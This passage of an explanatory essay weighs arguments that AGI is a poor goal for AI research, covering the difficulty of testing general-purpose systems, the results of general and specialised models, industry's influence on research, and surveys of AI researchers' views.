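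In their paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also respond to the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. The main example is the Levels of AGI framework, which separates disagreements about goals, forecasts and risks, and grades AI in stages, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that work like this might avoid some of the traps, but they would still drop the goal. People often favour AGI because it gives the field one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The words "general" and "intelligence" also raise such high expectations that careful definitions won't stop people from projecting utopias or disasters onto them. In a Tech Policy Press discussion of the paper, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, one participant describes AGI as a narrative for advancing whatever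 technology people in power already want.

The argument about unity is the less convincing of the two. "Curing cancer" is also a vague goal that covers many diseases, yet each clinical trial has an exact question and an agreed measure of success. A distant goal harms research only if researchers let it replace specific ones.

If researchers insist on a shared goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is at least as vague as AGI. OpenAI already describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so it could adopt the new goal without changing anything it does. They respond that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of, say, patients. But those checks work only after someone has decided which patients and which needs to consider, so the research would still be guided by specific goals.

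### Can anyone test a system meant for everything?

Gebru and Torres object to AGI on engineering grounds. Engineers test a product under standard operating conditions, the circumstances in which it has to work. For a bridge, these include the heaviest traffic and the strongest wind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues relay the objection that nobody can specify such conditions for a system advertised as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope, according to Jaiswal.

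Some people who work on AGI safety accept much of this. In the post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, a former engineer recalls knowing exactly what each part of a machine was supposed to measure, how often and with how much error. Nobody knows what an AGI that could do the job of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, should be doing at any given time, and the post calls this "the whole point" of such a system. People would want an AGI to run a company because they can't write down the right decision for every situation themselves.

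Suppose, for example, that a hospital wants a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program receives a fixed set of measurements from adults on the wards and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Testers run it on the records of 10,000 past patients, 500 of whom developed sepsis. It raises an alarm for 400 of those 500 (80 percent) and for 950 of the other 9,500 (10 percent), so about 30 percent of its alarms are correct. The hospital can decide whether that is good enough, and it knows where the result doesn't apply, such as on a children's ward.

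Suppose a parent asks a general assistant about a child's fever, the right dose of a medicine, and how to word an email to the school. The assistant can receive any text, and many answers would be acceptable. No set of 10,000 past requests represents everything people will ask next year. A high score on medical exam questions doesn't measure how often the assistant goes wrong when a frightened parent forgets to mention the most important symptom.

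Narrow systems can fail too. The health records company Epic made a sepsis tool that seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use it to illustrate how hard it is to anticipate every condition a tool will meet in practice. But a hospital can discover the fault in such a tool by comparing its alarms with patients' diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations which predict things like crime or child maltreatment mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods, and that safety is a major reason.

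Developers reply that they do test general models, but in other ways. They try a model on a sample of many kinds of task and run capability evaluations, which check whether it can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon. They also hire "red teams" to provoke bad behaviour, and they monitor the model after release. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey, asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about such measures. Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies trying to build AGI should use capability evaluations, outside audits and red teams. The survey did not test how well these methods work.

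Society already relies on similar methods for people. Doctors can't be tested on every possible patient, so they sit exams that sample what they know, work under supervision and can lose their licence. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because a fault in a popular model can affect millions of users at once, far more people than one doctor's bad habit could.

The main limit of sampling is that it can't rule out rare failures, which add up at that scale. If a model completes 1,000 sampled tasks without a serious failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. At 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 300,000 serious failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles real requests and that the model hasn't seen the answers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that test questions often leak into training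 data, which inflates scores.

The other methods also have gaps. A red team can find faults but can't prove that none remain, and monitoring usually finds harm after somebody has suffered it. The *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023), written while the EU was drafting its AI Act, warned that if regulators endorsed narrow evaluation methods, testing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that definitions of AI based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They wanted to know whether a system can automate research, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. AAAI's report on the future of AI research (2025) still listed as an open question whether developers should address safety during design, just before release or continuously afterwards.

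People can test a general system for specific uses, so the claim that nobody can test one is too strong. But nobody can certify one as safe for every use. A hospital could test a general assistant for summarising patients' notes and allow staff to use it only for that. This would give the system the limited scope that Gebru and Torres want. It would not protect a parent at home, who can ask the same model for medical advice, a use no one has tested.

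### Did the pursuit of generality pay off?

General-purpose models produced much of the year's most impressive work in software and mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), these models now outperform human experts on tests of doctoral-level science and competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, the best score rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent. Specialised systems did well too. Models trained only to predict the weather have made hurricane forecasts more accurate.

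These results weaken two of the six complaints. A single kind of model can fix software and prove theorems, so it is hard to argue that generality lacks engineering merit. Computer-checked proofs are also not vague science, because each one is either valid or not.

They give less support to AGI as a goal. A company could build broad models because one product for many customers makes more money than a hundred narrow ones. The results also fit the paper's first recommendation well, since the general models were given specific tasks, such as proving a particular conjecture or making a failing program pass its tests. The same kind of model did much worse on Epoch AI's everyday research tasks, where success was harder to define.

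Nobody can observe what the field would have achieved if it had divided its money and chips differently. Weather models show that specialised research can succeed, but not that an extra billion dollars would have done more good there than if spent on general models. Success in either kind of research also doesn't resolve the complaint about who chooses the goals, because a nurse who had no say in what AI companies built doesn't gain one when one of their models proves a theorem.

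### Has research become narrower?

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls that ten years earlier, people who wanted to build AGI, or feared it, were on the fringe, and a researcher could avoid them. She says they have since moved to the forefront of AI funding, and she feels they are "preventing me from doing my job".

Figures on who builds the largest models support part of this account. Companies produced more than 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford's annual survey of the field, as quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. Even the top universities have only a fraction of the computing power many companies use. AAAI's report asks whether academics need much bigger computing budgets, and whether partnerships with companies would create too large a conflict of interest. In the survey that accompanied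 the report, 58 percent of respondents to the ethics and safety questions were concerned about a lack of resources for AI ethics research.

This is evidence that companies have more influence over AI research, but it doesn't measure whether researchers study fewer topics. Measuring that would require counting the papers, grants and computing time that went to each topic over the years. If the variety had fallen, the cause could be the cost of large models and the hope of profit, which would attract companies even if nobody had coined the term AGI. The long neglect of neural networks shows that the field can become too narrow for reasons other than the pursuit of AGI.

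Research on AI with a physical body may be one neglected topic. Three-quarters of those who answered AAAI's survey questions about it agreed that a body is important for the future of AI research. But only 31 percent of respondents chose to answer those questions, and they were probably the ones most interested in robots.

The history of AI in AAAI's report gives another reason to worry about grand goals. The field went through several "winters", periods of disappointment that followed excessive promises. Other computer scientists came to distrust it, and many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. If companies promise AGI and fail to deliver it, researchers who made no such promise could lose their funding too.

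### What do AI researchers think of the goal?

AAAI's survey had the most direct questions about AGI. It had 475 respondents, 67 percent of them from universities and 53 percent from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Asked to choose a priority, 77 percent preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 percent preferred pursuing AGI directly. The question was lopsided, so the result does not clearly show that respondents rejected AGI as the main goal. Few people would vote against an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and someone who chose it might also want AGI, as long as it was safe. Most respondents either did not support a halt to AGI research or thought that nobody could enforce one, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*.

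In the survey's most quoted result, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, said that vast investment in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results "always seemed to me to be misplaced" (quoted in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*). A researcher can agree with Russell and still want to reach AGI by another route. The survey also predates the results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

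O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is much larger, with 4,260 usable responses from researchers who had recently published AI papers, but it dates from the summer of 2024. Only about 8 percent of the people invited took part, and 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so it may underrepresent company researchers. Of the respondents, 51 percent considered AGI inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent took neither side. Believing AGI is inevitable is different from wanting it, but those who believed it were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten of all respondents opposed developing AI that quickly and 29 percent supported it.

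A majority also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. This is the best support for the critics' complaint about who chooses the goals, because it comes from researchers whose work those priorities affect. But when respondents described their greatest worry about AI in their own words, under 1 percent mentioned the norms or direction of AI research. About 5 percent mentioned hype and 3 percent existential risk, while malicious use came first with 11 percent. Of those who did not think AGI inevitable, 10 percent named hype, compared with 2 percent of those who did.

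When asked how governments should change their funding of AI research, respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less keen on military AI. Healthcare and education are closer than AGI to the specific, useful goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. But a researcher could support AGI as the quickest way to better medicine, and respondents to the survey did not have to choose between AGI and more specific goals.
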